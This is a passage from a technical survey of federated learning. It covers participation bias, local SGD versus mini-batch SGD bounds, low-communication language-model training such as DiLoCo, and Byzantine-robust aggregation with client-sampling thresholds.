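| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 82.0% | 62.1% |
| FedSWE, k = 100 | 85.8% | 64.2% |
| MIFA | 84.1% | 65.5% |
| FedVARP | 84.3% | 66.0% |
| FedAvg with known availabilities | 86.0% | 67.3% |

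FedSWE outperforms FedAvg on both datasets, but on CIFAR-10 the methods that use more memory or more information outperform FedSWE. Its convergence proof requires independent participation and a minimum average availability for every client in each window of P rounds. The guarantee is extremely weak for windows longer than one round. For example, with n = k = 100, P = 2 and an average availability of one half, it ensures only that the squared disagreement between clients falls by about four parts in 10¹⁶ per window.

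FedSWE also suits hospitals better than phones, because a client that has never taken part still holds the initial model. If it first appears in round 3,000, it trains that old model and multiplies the resulting update by about 3,000.

### When an adversary decides who falls silent

All these corrections rely on hearing from every client eventually. An attacker who can block connections but not alter messages, for example by jamming a network, can prevent that. If the attacker can silence a fraction ε of the clients in each round, it does more damage by always blocking the same clients than by blocking different ones in turn. When it rotates so that all clients keep equal weight over a window, Wang and Ji's δ² is zero and the attack causes no lasting bias.

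A short argument shows how much error no algorithm can avoid. Let every client have a loss of the form ½(x − u)², with u = 0 for all the clients that the server can hear. The silenced clients either all have u = D or all have u = −D, so the shared optimum is either εD or −εD. The server receives exactly the same messages in both cases. Whatever model it chooses, in at least one case its expected squared distance from the optimum is ε²D² or more. The heterogeneity is ζ² = ε(1 − ε)D², and the gradient of the shared loss equals the distance from the optimum, so in that case

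$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f(x)\|^2\;\ge\;\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,\zeta^2 .$$

If an attacker silences a tenth of the clients, the squared gradient can therefore stay at ζ²/9 however long training lasts. Reweighting cannot help, because the server has no updates from those clients to reweight. Stored updates help only if the attack begins after the silenced clients have reported, and they become outdated as training continues.

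Plain FedAvg comes within a constant factor of this limit if all the remaining clients take part. The deviations of all n clients' gradients from their mean sum to zero, so those of the remaining clients balance those of the silenced ones. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared deviation of the remaining clients' average is at most εζ²/(1 − ε). This bound holds in every round, and therefore for the average over any window, so it can be used as δ²(P) in Wang and Ji's theorem.

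That theorem assumes that the attacker chooses whom to silence without looking at the gradient noise. An attacker who can read the updates before blocking them can do harm even if all clients have identical data. Suppose K = 1 and each gradient is off by +σ or −σ with equal probability. If the attacker blocks a fraction ε of the clients, all with errors of +σ, the remaining errors average −εσ/(1 − ε) instead of zero. With ε = 0.1, this bias is −0.11σ in every round, so it does not average out over time. Larger batches reduce the bias because they lower σ, but adding more clients does not.

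## Whether local steps beat one large batch

If every client takes part in every round, sampling noise and participation bias disappear, but local steps still cause drift. Local steps are worth using only if the same number of gradients could not produce a better model another way. The obvious alternative is mini-batch SGD, which uses one large batch per round. In local SGD, each client computes K stochastic gradients per round and uses them for K successive steps. In mini-batch SGD, each client computes all K at the shared model $x^t$ and sends their average, and the server takes a single step along the mean of all nK gradients. Over T rounds, both methods compute nKT gradients and communicate T times. Mini-batch SGD has no drift because all gradients in a round are computed at the same point, but it moves the model only T times, compared with KT times for local SGD.

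The theory below assumes full participation (S = n) and, except where noted, convex losses. The graph of a convex loss never rises above the straight line between any two of its points.

### What each method guarantees

Let D be the distance from the initial model to the optimum $x^\star$. According to Patel, Stich and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Smoothness Constant?*, the worst-case error of mini-batch SGD is, up to a constant factor,

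$$\frac{LD^2}{T}+\frac{\sigma D}{\sqrt{nKT}} .$$

The σ term comes from gradient noise, averaged over all the gradients in the run. LD²/T is the error that remains after T steps even if every gradient is exact. Steps much longer than 1/L can overshoot, so a more accurate gradient does not let the server move further. Once the noise is small, increasing K therefore helps little. Heterogeneity does not appear in the bound because the method is SGD on the shared loss.

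The guarantee for local SGD depends on how one limits the differences between clients. Woodworth and colleagues, in *Minibatch vs Local SGD for Heterogeneous Distributed Learning* (2020), assume that ζ² bounds the gradient differences at every x. The error is then at most of order

$$\frac{LD^2}{KT}+\frac{\sigma D}{\sqrt{nKT}}+\frac{(L\sigma^2D^4)^{1/3}}{K^{1/3}T^{2/3}}+\frac{(L\zeta^2D^4)^{1/3}}{T^{2/3}} .$$

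The exact-gradient error is K times smaller for local SGD than for mini-batch SGD because the model takes K times as many steps, but the guarantee for local SGD has two additional terms. The term with σ^{2/3} comes from the separate random movement of the local models and does not shrink as more clients join. The term with ζ comes from drift. Local SGD has the better guarantee if σ and ζ are both small enough.

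### Why limits on gradient differences are not enough

A bound on gradient differences at every x is a very strong assumption. Quadratic losses satisfy it only if all clients have the same Hessian, which is why it failed in the first section's example. *The Limits and Potentials of Local SGD for Distributed Heterogeneous Learning* (Patel, Glasgow and colleagues, 2024) points out that when clients have identical Hessians, their gradients differ only by a constant vector. The clients can measure this vector in one round and subtract it, after which, without noise, the problem is equivalent to one where they all have the same data. Woodworth and colleagues had already shown that when clients have the same data, local SGD beats mini-batch SGD only if a single client training alone would also beat it. We can therefore conclude little from the 2020 guarantee about clients that need each other's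 data.

A weaker assumption limits the clients' gradients only at the shared optimum, where they average to zero. The heterogeneity at the optimum, $\zeta_\star^2$, satisfies

$$\zeta_\star^2\;\ge\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla f_i(x^\star)\|^2 .$$

$\zeta_\star$ is zero if all clients share an optimum, even if their losses differ everywhere else. Patel and colleagues proved in 2024 that if a bound on $\zeta_\star$ is the only assumption about how clients differ, the best possible guarantee for local SGD contains $LD^2/T$ instead of $LD^2/(KT)$. Local SGD then has no advantage over mini-batch SGD, even with exact gradients and $\zeta_\star=0$.

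An example with two clients and two parameters shows why. Each client's loss is L/2 times the squared distance from a line. The two lines cross at the optimum at an angle of 8.1 degrees, and the shared model starts midway between them, at distance 1 from the crossing. A client that takes unlimited local steps reaches the nearest point on its own line, where its loss is zero, and stops. Averaging the two clients' points brings the model only 0.5% closer to the crossing. After 100 rounds, the model has covered about 39% of the distance, and the error has fallen only from 0.0025 L to 0.0009 L. For a longer run, choosing a narrower angle slows progress in the same way, so the error stays of order LD²/T for any K.

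If the lines are perpendicular, unlimited local steps halve the distance to the optimum in every round, and with a server step size of 2 they reach it in one round. But for every number of rounds, the 2024 paper constructs losses on which no combination of local and server step sizes avoids the error of order LD²/T.

Patel and colleagues also prove a limit for a much wider class of algorithms, those that change a parameter only after some gradient has shown that it matters. With T rounds and K gradients per client and round, none of them can guarantee an error below the order of

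$$\frac{LD^2}{T^2}+\frac{\sigma D}{\sqrt{nKT}},$$

even if all clients share an optimum. Accelerated mini-batch SGD, which adds a form of momentum to the server's steps, achieves exactly this. Under a limit on gradients at the optimum, one large batch per round is therefore the best use of the K gradients in the worst case.

### When the clients' curvature is similar

In the example with two lines, the clients agree on the optimum but not on the curvature. Each client's Hessian differs from the average by about 0.07 L. The second-order heterogeneity τ limits such differences. It is a constant for which

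$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big\|\nabla f_i(x)-\nabla f_i(y)-\big(\nabla f(x)-\nabla f(y)\big)\big\|^2\le\tau^2\|x-y\|^2\quad\text{for all }x,y .$$

This condition holds if the average squared distance between the clients' Hessians and the shared Hessian is at most τ² everywhere. The condition always holds with τ = 2L, so assuming it is useful only if τ is much smaller than L.

Linear regression separates the two kinds of heterogeneity because its Hessian depends only on the inputs, not on the values to be predicted. Suppose two hospitals have patients of similar ages and weights, but the same drug works better in one hospital. Then τ is near zero and $\zeta_\star$ is not. If the drug works identically in both but one hospital treats mostly children, τ is large, while $\zeta_\star$ can be zero. Patel's doctoral thesis, *What Makes Local Updates Effective* (2025), varies the two separately in simulated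 regressions.

The 2024 paper conjectured that local SGD beats mini-batch SGD when τ, $\zeta_\star$ and the noise are all small and the curvature of the shared loss changes slowly. Patel and co-authors first confirmed the benefit of a small τ for strongly convex losses, but with restrictions on μ that prevented them from extending the result to all convex losses. Patel and colleagues closed this gap in 2026 with a bound of order

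$$\frac{LD^2}{KT}+\frac{(L\tau^2)^{1/3}D^2}{T^{2/3}}+\frac{(L\zeta_\star^2D^4)^{1/3}}{T^{2/3}}$$

plus the same two noise terms as before. The proof replaces the bound on gradient differences at every x with one that holds only along the path of the averaged model:

1. The damage from drift is proportional to L times the mean squared distance between the local models and their average.
2. That distance is at most of order η²K²V, plus noise, where V is the largest average squared gradient difference along the path.
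3. V is at most $2\tau^2A^2+2\zeta_\star^2$, where A is the greatest distance of the averaged model from the optimum.
4. If η is small enough, drift cannot carry the averaged model far away, so A stays within a constant factor of D.

V is therefore of order $\tau^2D^2+\zeta_\star^2$. Without noise, the error is at most of order D²/(ηKT) + Lη²K²V, and the best η makes this (LVD⁴)^{1/3}/T^{2/3}. This bound doesn't depend on the number of local steps K, because progress and drift both depend on the product ηK. Doubling K requires halving η to keep drift from growing.

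Comparing this with the mini-batch rate gives the conditions under which local SGD has the better guarantee. K must be well above 1, and up to constants,

$$\tau\lesssim\frac{L}{\sqrt T},\qquad\zeta_\star\lesssim\frac{LD}{\sqrt T},\qquad\sigma\lesssim LD\sqrt{\frac KT} .$$

The clients in the line example have τ = 0.07 L, close to the limit of 0.1 L for 100 rounds.

### The bounds in numbers

Patel and colleagues also give an alternative bound for local SGD. With exact gradients and constant factors ignored, it is $LD^2/(KT)+\tau D^2/\sqrt T+\zeta_\star D/\sqrt T$. Under the same conditions, Tovmasyan and colleagues proved a bound of $(L/K+\tau)D^2/T$ for SCAFFOLD. If $L=D=1$, $T=100$, $K=10$ and $\zeta_\star=0.001$, the bounds are $0.0011+0.1\tau$ for local SGD and $0.001+0.01\tau$ for SCAFFOLD.

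| Method | τ = 0.001 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-batch SGD | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Local SGD, main bound | 0.0019 | 0.0115 |
| Local SGD, alternative bound | 0.0012 | 0.0111 |
| SCAFFOLD | 0.0010 | 0.0020 |
| Accelerated mini-batch SGD | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

When clients' losses have nearly equal curvature, local SGD is five to eight times as accurate as mini-batch SGD. With τ = 0.1, its guarantee is slightly worse. Local SGD also loses its advantage after roughly (L/τ)² rounds, because the mini-batch error falls as 1/T and the drift terms fall more slowly. That is about a hundred rounds for τ = 0.1 and a million for τ = 0.001.

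Noise can also reverse the result. With ten clients, σ = 1 and τ = 0.001, the mini-batch error is about 0.02, while both local bounds are about 0.033.

SCAFFOLD beats mini-batch SGD in both columns. Its correction removes the terms that make plain local SGD sensitive to τ, so τ need only be well below L, rather than below L/√T. The version with this guarantee computes K extra gradients per client per round for the control variates.

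Accelerated mini-batch SGD has the lowest error in the table. For τ = 0.001, local SGD would still have an error of about 0.0002 even with unlimited local steps. However, this comparison favours the large batch, because only the mini-batch method is accelerated. Tovmasyan and colleagues list an accelerated method called Acc-S-DANE, in which each client approximately minimises a corrected version of its own loss, with a penalty that keeps it near the shared model. Its error is of order τD²/T², which is smaller than that of accelerated mini-batch SGD by a factor of L/τ. Local computation can therefore outperform accelerated mini-batch SGD when clients' losses have similar curvature, but nobody has shown this for plain FedAvg.

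### How far the assumptions hold

For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, Patel's thesis proves that an algorithm called CE-LSGD makes the best possible use of local steps when gradients are exact, and nearly the best when they are noisy. It also finds that small second-order heterogeneity is essential for any gain. This result does not cover FedAvg, because CE-LSGD corrects its gradients by comparing them on the same examples at two successive models, and it allows a single selected client to do all the local steps in a round. The non-convex guarantee that Tovmasyan and colleagues prove does not cover FedAvg either, because it is for a variant of SCAFFOLD in which one client trains and the others only compute gradients.

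For convex losses, the 2026 conditions require small $\zeta_\star$ and σ as well as small τ, so the thesis oversimplifies when it calls a small τ "necessary and sufficient" for local updates to beat mini-batch and centralised methods. Even with τ = 0, local SGD can settle away from the shared optimum. Suppose two clients share a loss with curvature L/2 to the left of zero and L to the right. Add $\zeta_\star x$ to one client's loss and subtract it from the other's. The shared optimum is at zero, but the clients' own optima are at $-2\zeta_\star/L$ and $\zeta_\star/L$, so with unlimited local steps the model settles at $-\zeta_\star/(2L)$. Patel and colleagues' lower bound uses a similar loss and relies on its abrupt change of curvature. They leave open whether smoother losses would avoid the penalty.

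All these bounds are also for the worst case over a class of losses, so a federation with a large τ can still do well if the clients' errors cancel, as they did in some of the earlier examples.

Whether real clients have a small τ is mostly conjecture. In *Mime*, Karimireddy, Jaggi and colleagues (2020) "expect the clients to be similar" and therefore expect τ to be much smaller than L. *Faster federated optimization under second-order similarity* (2022) gives a statistical reason to expect this when clients draw their data from a common source, because their average curvatures become more alike as each client's dataset grows. This argument applies best to hospitals with many similar patients, or to groups of similar clients, and least to phones, which hold few examples each and draw them from different sources.

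The closest thing to a measurement of τ is the estimate by Wang, Wang and colleagues, from the section on sampling noise, that $L_h$ was about 160 times smaller than the smoothness of the shared loss. If τ were equally small relative to L, local SGD would keep its advantage for some 26,000 rounds. But τ may be much larger, because $L_h$ allows clients' errors to cancel and τ does not. The ResNet-18 experiments of Tovmasyan and colleagues count against local steps, since SCAFFOLD did worse than mini-batch SGD when the clients held very different classes.

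### Language models trained across data centres

The largest tests of local steps now come from language models. The standard way to train these models, data-parallel training, gives each group of chips a share of every batch and averages the groups' gradients after every step, which requires fast connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* estimates that training a model with 671 billion parameters this way would take 5,000 years over home connections with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second.

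DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, is FedAvg with different optimisers. Each replica, a group of chips, takes K steps with AdamW, an optimiser that scales every parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. The server averages the updates and applies the average with Nesterov momentum, the same kind of acceleration used in accelerated mini-batch SGD.

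In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods with K = 30 and the same amount of training text. They tuned each method separately for models up to 2.4 billion parameters and extrapolated the settings to larger ones. The table gives the loss on unseen text.

| Parameters | Data-parallel | DiLoCo, n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 8 |
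|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.482 | 3.508 | 3.554 | 3.621 |
| 335 million | 2.784 | 2.777 | 2.788 | 2.808 | 2.841 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.086 | 2.096 | not tested |

Data-parallel training is a stronger baseline than the mini-batch SGD in the theory because it takes KT steps and communicates after each one. In the numerical example above, its error would be 0.001 instead of 0.01. This makes DiLoCo's result strong, since it comes within about 1% of data-parallel training at 2.4 billion parameters, even with eight replicas. The gap also shrinks as models grow.

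The cases where DiLoCo wins are weaker evidence for local steps. A single replica, which has no other replicas to drift from and saves no communication, also beats data-parallel training at every size, so the gain must come from the server's occasional momentum step. At 2.4 billion parameters, the loss is 1.5% higher with eight replicas than with one.

Charles and colleagues also varied K from 1 to 300. The loss was highest at K = 1. Above K = 1, it rose with K, but less for larger models. They kept the batch size and local step size tuned for K = 30, which may have put K = 1 at a disadvantage.

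In the same paper, data-parallel training got worse quickly as the batch grew, while DiLoCo hardly changed. Mini-batch SGD with the same communication as DiLoCo at K = 30 would need batches thirty times as large, so it would probably do badly. Because DiLoCo tolerates larger batches, it also needs fewer steps in total. Together with K = 30, this presumably explains how the 4- and 10-billion-parameter runs cut communication more than a hundredfold. In a simulation of the 10-billion-parameter model, data-parallel training needed a connection of 105 gigabits per second to keep the chips computing half the time. DiLoCo needed 3 gigabits per second with K = 50 and 0.5 with K = 300.

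More recent systems keep K in the same range. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) uses eight replicas and K = 30 by default. *AutoLoCo* (2026) lets K change during training, as McMahan and colleagues suggested for FedAvg.

Google's Decoupled DiLoCo divides the model into 24 pieces and sends one at every step, so each piece is synchronised every 24 steps and the network carries a steady load. Its server does not wait for replicas that have failed. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports that a 5-billion-parameter model trained with eight replicas averaged 69.8% on text benchmarks, against 70.1% for data-parallel training. With simulated failures among 1.2 million chips, the scores were 69.8% and 69.7%, but the chips did useful work 88% of the time with Decoupled DiLoCo and 58% with data-parallel training. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled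 DiLoCo*, reports that Google has also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In a simulation with eight data centres, the required bandwidth fell from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84.

In the largest training run over the open internet, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026, *Covenant-72B*) trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens (word pieces). Anyone with at least eight suitable chips could join. The peers took 30 local steps per round and sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 entries in their updates, each rounded to two bits. They added what they had left out to later updates. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) describes this method, SparseLoCo. It shrank each message more than 146-fold, so the peers needed only 70 seconds of communication for each 20-minute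 round of computation. INTELLECT-1, an earlier run with a model a seventh of the size, synchronised less often, every 100 steps, but needed 8.3 minutes of communication each time.

The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained in a data centre on almost twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, the model scored 80.6% and LLaMA-2-70B scored 84.3%. The two models used different data and training recipes, so these scores show that the method works at this scale, but they don't isolate any loss of accuracy caused by the local steps.

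DiLoCo's losses in the table rise with the number of replicas even though the replicas draw their text from the same source, so differences in τ or $\zeta_\star$ are an unlikely cause. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026) traces the problem to the local optimiser. With a fixed total batch, more replicas means a smaller batch for each, so each replica's AdamW has a noisier estimate of gradient size. AdamW divides by this estimate, and the average of these ratios is not the ratio of the averages. Averaging more replicas cannot remove the resulting error.

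### Why these results do not carry over to phones

As federated clients, DiLoCo's replicas are more like hospitals than phones. They differ from phones in four ways: there are usually between 2 and 20 of them, nearly all take part in every round, they keep their AdamW state between rounds, and they train on shares of one large body of text, which makes both kinds of heterogeneity small.

Updating the model from too few replicas at a time is harmful even in a data centre. In one test of *Decoupled DiLoCo* with chips of different speeds, the average score on image benchmarks was 25.7% when the server updated the model as soon as one of eight replicas had sent its results, and 37.6% when it waited for all eight. A short extra wait, which let more replicas into each update, raised the score to 37.0% without leaving chips idle.

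With sampled clients, a larger K does not reduce the sampling noise, whether clients use their gradients for local steps or for one large batch. *Mime* compares non-convex rates, and the bound it lists for plain FedAvg is the bound for SGD without local steps plus a term for drift. The original FedAvg experiments had mixed results on the two-digit split. Dividing a client's images into 60 local steps took fewer rounds than using them as one batch, but dividing them into 12 took more.

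Karimireddy and colleagues show that another algorithm, Mime, can do better without storing anything on the phones. The server first collects the sampled clients' gradients at $x^t$ and sends back their average c, along with its own momentum. Each client then takes K steps with its local gradient, corrected by subtracting its gradient at $x^t$ on the same examples and adding c. The momentum stays fixed during these steps, so a client's unusual data cannot distort it. With a suitable form of momentum and τ much smaller than L, Mime provably needs fewer rounds than any method without local steps, but each round requires an additional exchange of messages.

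## How many attackers land in a round

Client drift and sampling noise arise even if every client follows the algorithm, but a Byzantine client may send the server any update, whether through a software fault or on purpose. Of the n clients, b are Byzantine, and the server does not know which. Proofs treat all b as attackers who work together and know the algorithm and the honest clients' updates. An attacker can invent its data, so training aims to minimize the average loss over only the n − b honest clients. This is possible only if b is less than n/2. Otherwise the attackers could imitate an equally large group of honest clients with different data, and the server could not tell which group was honest.

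If the server takes a plain average, one attacker can control the model. To make the average of S updates equal v, the attacker sends Sv minus the sum of the other updates. For example, if nine honest clients send +1 for some parameter and the attacker sends −1,009, the average is −100. An attacker that cannot see the other updates can still swamp them by sending a large enough number. *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues, 2023) points out that a single client can push the model arbitrarily far from the solution.

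### Averages that limit outliers

Robust averaging replaces the plain average with a rule that limits the influence of outlying updates. Most rules have a tolerance $\hat b$, the largest number of attackers they can handle among the S updates.

- **Trimmed mean:** for each parameter, the server discards the $\hat b$ largest and the $\hat b$ smallest values and averages the rest.
- **Median:** for each parameter, the server takes the middle value.
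- **Nearest-neighbour mixing:** the server first replaces each update with the average of the $S-\hat b$ updates closest to it, including itself. It then applies another rule, such as the trimmed mean. Mixing makes honest updates more alike, which helps when clients' data differ.

The table shows what these rules output for a single parameter with seven updates and $\hat b=2$. The honest values lie between 0.8 and 1.2 and always average 1, and every attacker sends −100.

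| Rule | 2 attackers | 3 attackers | 4 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −27.9 | −42.3 | −56.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.9 | −32.8 | −66.4 |
| Median | 0.9 | 0.8 | −100 |
| Mixing, then trimmed mean | 1.0 | −32.7 | −66.4 |

The trimmed mean fails as soon as the attackers outnumber its tolerance, and the median fails once they are a majority.

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, analyse FedRo, which is FedAvg with a robust rule A in place of the average. They require that for any S updates, and for every subset H that contains $S-\hat b$ of them,

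$$\big\|A(\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_S)-\bar\Delta_H\big\|^2\;\le\;\kappa_{\text{rob}}\cdot\frac1{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\|\Delta_i-\bar\Delta_H\|^2,$$

where $\bar\Delta_H$ is the average over H. The subset stands for the honest clients, and the condition must hold for every such subset because the server does not know who is honest. The rule may miss the honest average, but only in proportion to how much the honest updates differ from one another. The best possible $\kappa_{\text{rob}}$ is of order $\hat b/S$, and the trimmed mean achieves it. A plain average fails for every value of $\kappa_{\text{rob}}$. If all honest clients send exactly 1, the right-hand side is zero, so the result must be exactly 1 whatever the attackers send.

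The criterion also requires $\hat b$ to be below S/2, so attackers must send fewer than half of the updates. Suppose five of ten updates are 0, the other five are 1, and $\hat b=5$. Either group could be H, and neither has any variation, so the rule would have to return both 0 and 1, which is impossible.

Malinovsky and colleagues use a stricter criterion, which requires the error to vanish as the share of attackers goes to zero. The median alone does not meet it, because the median of honest updates generally differs from their mean even without attackers. The median does meet it if the server first averages the updates in small random groups.

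Even under a good rule, attackers can still do some damage by keeping their updates within the spread of the honest ones. FedRo's squared gradient therefore stops falling at a level of order $(\hat b/S)\,\zeta^2$, plus a gradient-noise term that depends on the number of local steps.

### A minority overall, a majority in one round

The criterion applies to the S updates the server receives, so client sampling can cause it to fail even if attackers are a small minority of all n clients.

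1. A uniform sample contains Sb/n attackers on average, but the actual number varies from round to round.
2. If at least half of the sampled clients are attackers, no rule that sees only their updates can reliably recover the honest average.
3. One such round can ruin the whole run. The attackers can send updates of any length, and every later round starts from the model they produce. In the last round, they could undo all the training.
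4. If this happens in any one round with probability P, it happens at least once in T rounds with probability $1-(1-P)^T$, which approaches 1 as training goes on.

In the extreme case S = 1, an attacker has full control of any round in which the server draws it. The probability that the server draws no attacker in T rounds is $(1-b/n)^T$. If 1% of clients are attackers, this probability is 0.7% over 500 rounds.

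Now suppose 10% of a very large population are attackers and the server samples ten clients per round. The average sample contains one attacker. The probability of five or more is

$$P=\sum_{i=5}^{10}\binom{10}{i}\,0.1^i\,0.9^{10-i}\approx0.0016,$$

or about one round in 600. Over 500 rounds, the probability of at least one such round is about 56%. The table gives the same calculation for other sample sizes.

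| S | Attackers needed | 10% attackers: one round | 500 rounds | 20% attackers: one round | 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | almost certain | 0.2 | almost certain |
| 5 | 3 | 0.0086 | 99% | 0.058 | almost certain |
| 10 | 5 | 0.0016 | 56% | 0.033 | almost certain |
| 20 | 10 | 0.000007 | 0.4% | 0.0026 | 73% |
| 50 | 25 | about 10⁻¹² | negligible | 0.000002 | 0.1% |

The risk is lower in a small federation because each attacker the server draws leaves fewer to draw. With 100 clients, ten of them attackers, the probability for S = 10 is 0.0007 per round and 29% over 500 rounds.

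### How many clients are enough

Allouah and colleagues turn this calculation into a condition on the sample size. Let $P_{\text{fail}}$ be the acceptable risk that, at least once in T rounds, the sample contains more than $\hat b$ attackers. With $\hat b/S$ between b/n and ½, it is enough that

$$S\;\ge\;\min\left\{n,\;\frac{\ln(T/P_{\text{fail}})}{D(\hat b/S,\;b/n)}\right\},\qquad D(\alpha,\beta)=\alpha\ln\frac\alpha\beta+(1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\beta}.$$

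D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how unlikely a sampled attacker share of α is when the true share is β. The probability that attackers make up at least a share α of the sample is at most $e^{-SD}$. The condition keeps this probability below $P_{\text{fail}}/T$ in each round, so the probability that it happens in at least one of the T rounds stays below $P_{\text{fail}}$.

Since $\hat b$ and S both appear on the right-hand side, the condition is awkward to use directly. Choosing $\hat b$ just below S/2 gives an explicit threshold:

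$$S_{\text{th}}=\left\lceil\frac{\ln(4T/P_{\text{fail}})}{D(\tfrac12,\;b/n)}\right\rceil+2 .$$

For 500 rounds and 99% confidence, the numerator is ln 200,000 = 12.21. With 10% attackers, D is 0.511 and the ratio is 23.9, which rounds up to 24, so the threshold is 24 + 2 = 26 clients. With 20% attackers, D falls to 0.223 and the threshold rises to 57.

At this threshold, the rule has to tolerate far more attackers than the average sample contains. With S = 26 and 10% attackers, the expected number is 2.6, but Allouah and colleagues set the tolerance to 11, which is 42% of the sample. The lasting error is proportional to that share. Larger samples vary less, so the tolerance can be tighter. By the same calculation it is 26 of 100 clients, or 26%, and 66 of 369, or 18%. It can never fall below the true share of 10%. This leads to a second threshold,

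$$S_{\text{opt}}=\left\lceil\max\left\{\frac1{(\frac12-\frac bn)^2},\;\frac{3}{b/n}\right\}\ln\frac{4T}{P_{\text{fail}}}\right\rceil+2,$$

beyond which the lasting error is within a constant factor of the best that any sample size allows. More clients then barely reduce the damage from attackers, although they still reduce sampling noise.

| Attackers | First threshold | Second threshold |
|---|---|---|
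| 5% | 17 | 735 |
| 10% | 26 | 369 |
| 20% | 57 | 186 |
| 30% | 143 | 308 |
| 40% | 601 | 1,223 |

If a threshold exceeds n, the server has to use every client. With 20 hospitals, this happens even when only 10% are attackers. For phones, the thresholds are low because they do not depend on n and grow only with the logarithm of T. Even for 10,000 rounds, the first threshold is 32 clients at 10% attackers and 71 at 20%. Phone systems usually sample at least that many, so they are unlikely to draw a majority of attackers by chance.

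The first threshold is higher than necessary. If 10% of a large population are attackers, sampling 19 clients keeps the risk below 1%, by exact calculation. Allouah and colleagues also prove that much smaller samples fail, and they describe the threshold as tight up to a constant factor. That factor is large, since for the settings above their proof of failure applies only to samples of two or three clients.

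They also looked for the threshold experimentally, training a convolutional network for 500 rounds on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters. Of the 150 clients, 30 were attackers, and the server used nearest-neighbour mixing with the trimmed mean. Training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients per round. A threshold of 30 is about half the guaranteed threshold of 57, but it agrees well with the exact probabilities for this federation. With ten clients per round, attackers make up at least half the sample in about 14 of the 500 rounds on average. The chance of at least one such round is 43% with 20 clients and 1.3% with 30.

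### Attackers who are always available

These probabilities assume that attackers are no more likely to take part than honest clients. Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, drop that assumption. If attackers are available with probability $a_B$ and honest clients with probability $a_H$, the attackers' expected share of the available clients is about

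$$\frac{b\,a_B}{b\,a_B+(n-b)\,a_H}.$$

Suppose 10% of clients are attackers whose machines are always online, while the honest clients are phones that are available a tenth of the time. Attackers then make up 53% of the available clients, and a larger sample makes an attacker majority more likely. If the server selects clients by the loss they report, attackers can also raise their share by reporting false losses.

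Attackers can also wait for rounds with few participants. A server can refuse to update the model in such rounds, or save the updates until enough have arrived. Maric and Abbas simulated both methods with 200 clients, 15% of them attackers. About six clients took part in a typical round, and the server combined their updates using the median. Skipping every round with fewer than eight clients prevented sudden jumps in the error but slowed training. Saving the updates also prevented the jumps and slowed training only a little. However, the simulated attackers took part at random, so the experiment does not show how well either method works against attackers who choose which rounds to join.

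### Remembering absent clients

The server can avoid depending on the current sample by also using what absent clients sent earlier. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2026) proposes DeMoA, an algorithm in which the server applies the robust rule to inputs from all n clients in every round, so attackers always supply b of the n inputs, whichever clients are sampled. For each client i, the server stores a momentum vector $m_i$, a running average of that client's gradients that starts at zero. With p = S/n and a constant α between 0 and 1, a round works as follows.

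1. The server samples each client independently with probability p, so S is now the average number of participants.
2. Each sampled client computes one stochastic gradient $g_i(x^t)$ and sends back its new momentum, $(1-\alpha p)\,m_i+\alpha\,g_i(x^t)$.
3. For each absent client, the server shrinks the stored momentum to $(1-\alpha p)\,m_i$.
4. The server applies the robust rule to all n vectors and moves the model a step in the opposite direction.

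Absent clients' momentum therefore fades as it ages. If the server left it unchanged, old momentum would add extra variance.

Momentum also helps against an attack called "A Little Is Enough", in which attackers shift their updates in the same direction every round, but by less than the normal spread of honest updates. A robust rule cannot distinguish these updates from honest ones, and the small shifts add up. Averaging gradients over time narrows the honest spread, so attackers must make smaller shifts to stay hidden. Otsuka and colleagues criticise FedRo for lacking this averaging, for needing too many clients per round to save communication, and for having no protection if attackers get a majority. The communication objection is strong for ten hospitals, where FedRo needs all of them, but weak for a million phones, where 26 or 57 clients are a tiny sample.

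Otsuka and colleagues tested DeMoA with ten clients, two of them attackers, and a participation rate of 10%, so on average one client took part per round. In about 16% of rounds, at least half of the participants were attackers. The model was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 under five kinds of attack. FedAvg and a version with momentum, both using a robust rule instead of the average, collapsed within the first pass over the data. DeMoA trained stably and reached the highest accuracy in most settings when its rule was centred clipping, which shortens updates that lie far from a reference point. It performed poorly with some other rules, which Otsuka and colleagues say could not handle low participation combined with many attackers.

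The proof covers a far smaller share of attackers than the 20% used in the experiment. In the simplest case, with exact gradients and a typical constant for the robust rule, the share must be below 1/(600(1 − p)), which is about 0.19% at 10% participation. Within this limit, the lasting error is of order $(b/n)\,\zeta^2$ and does not grow as participation falls.

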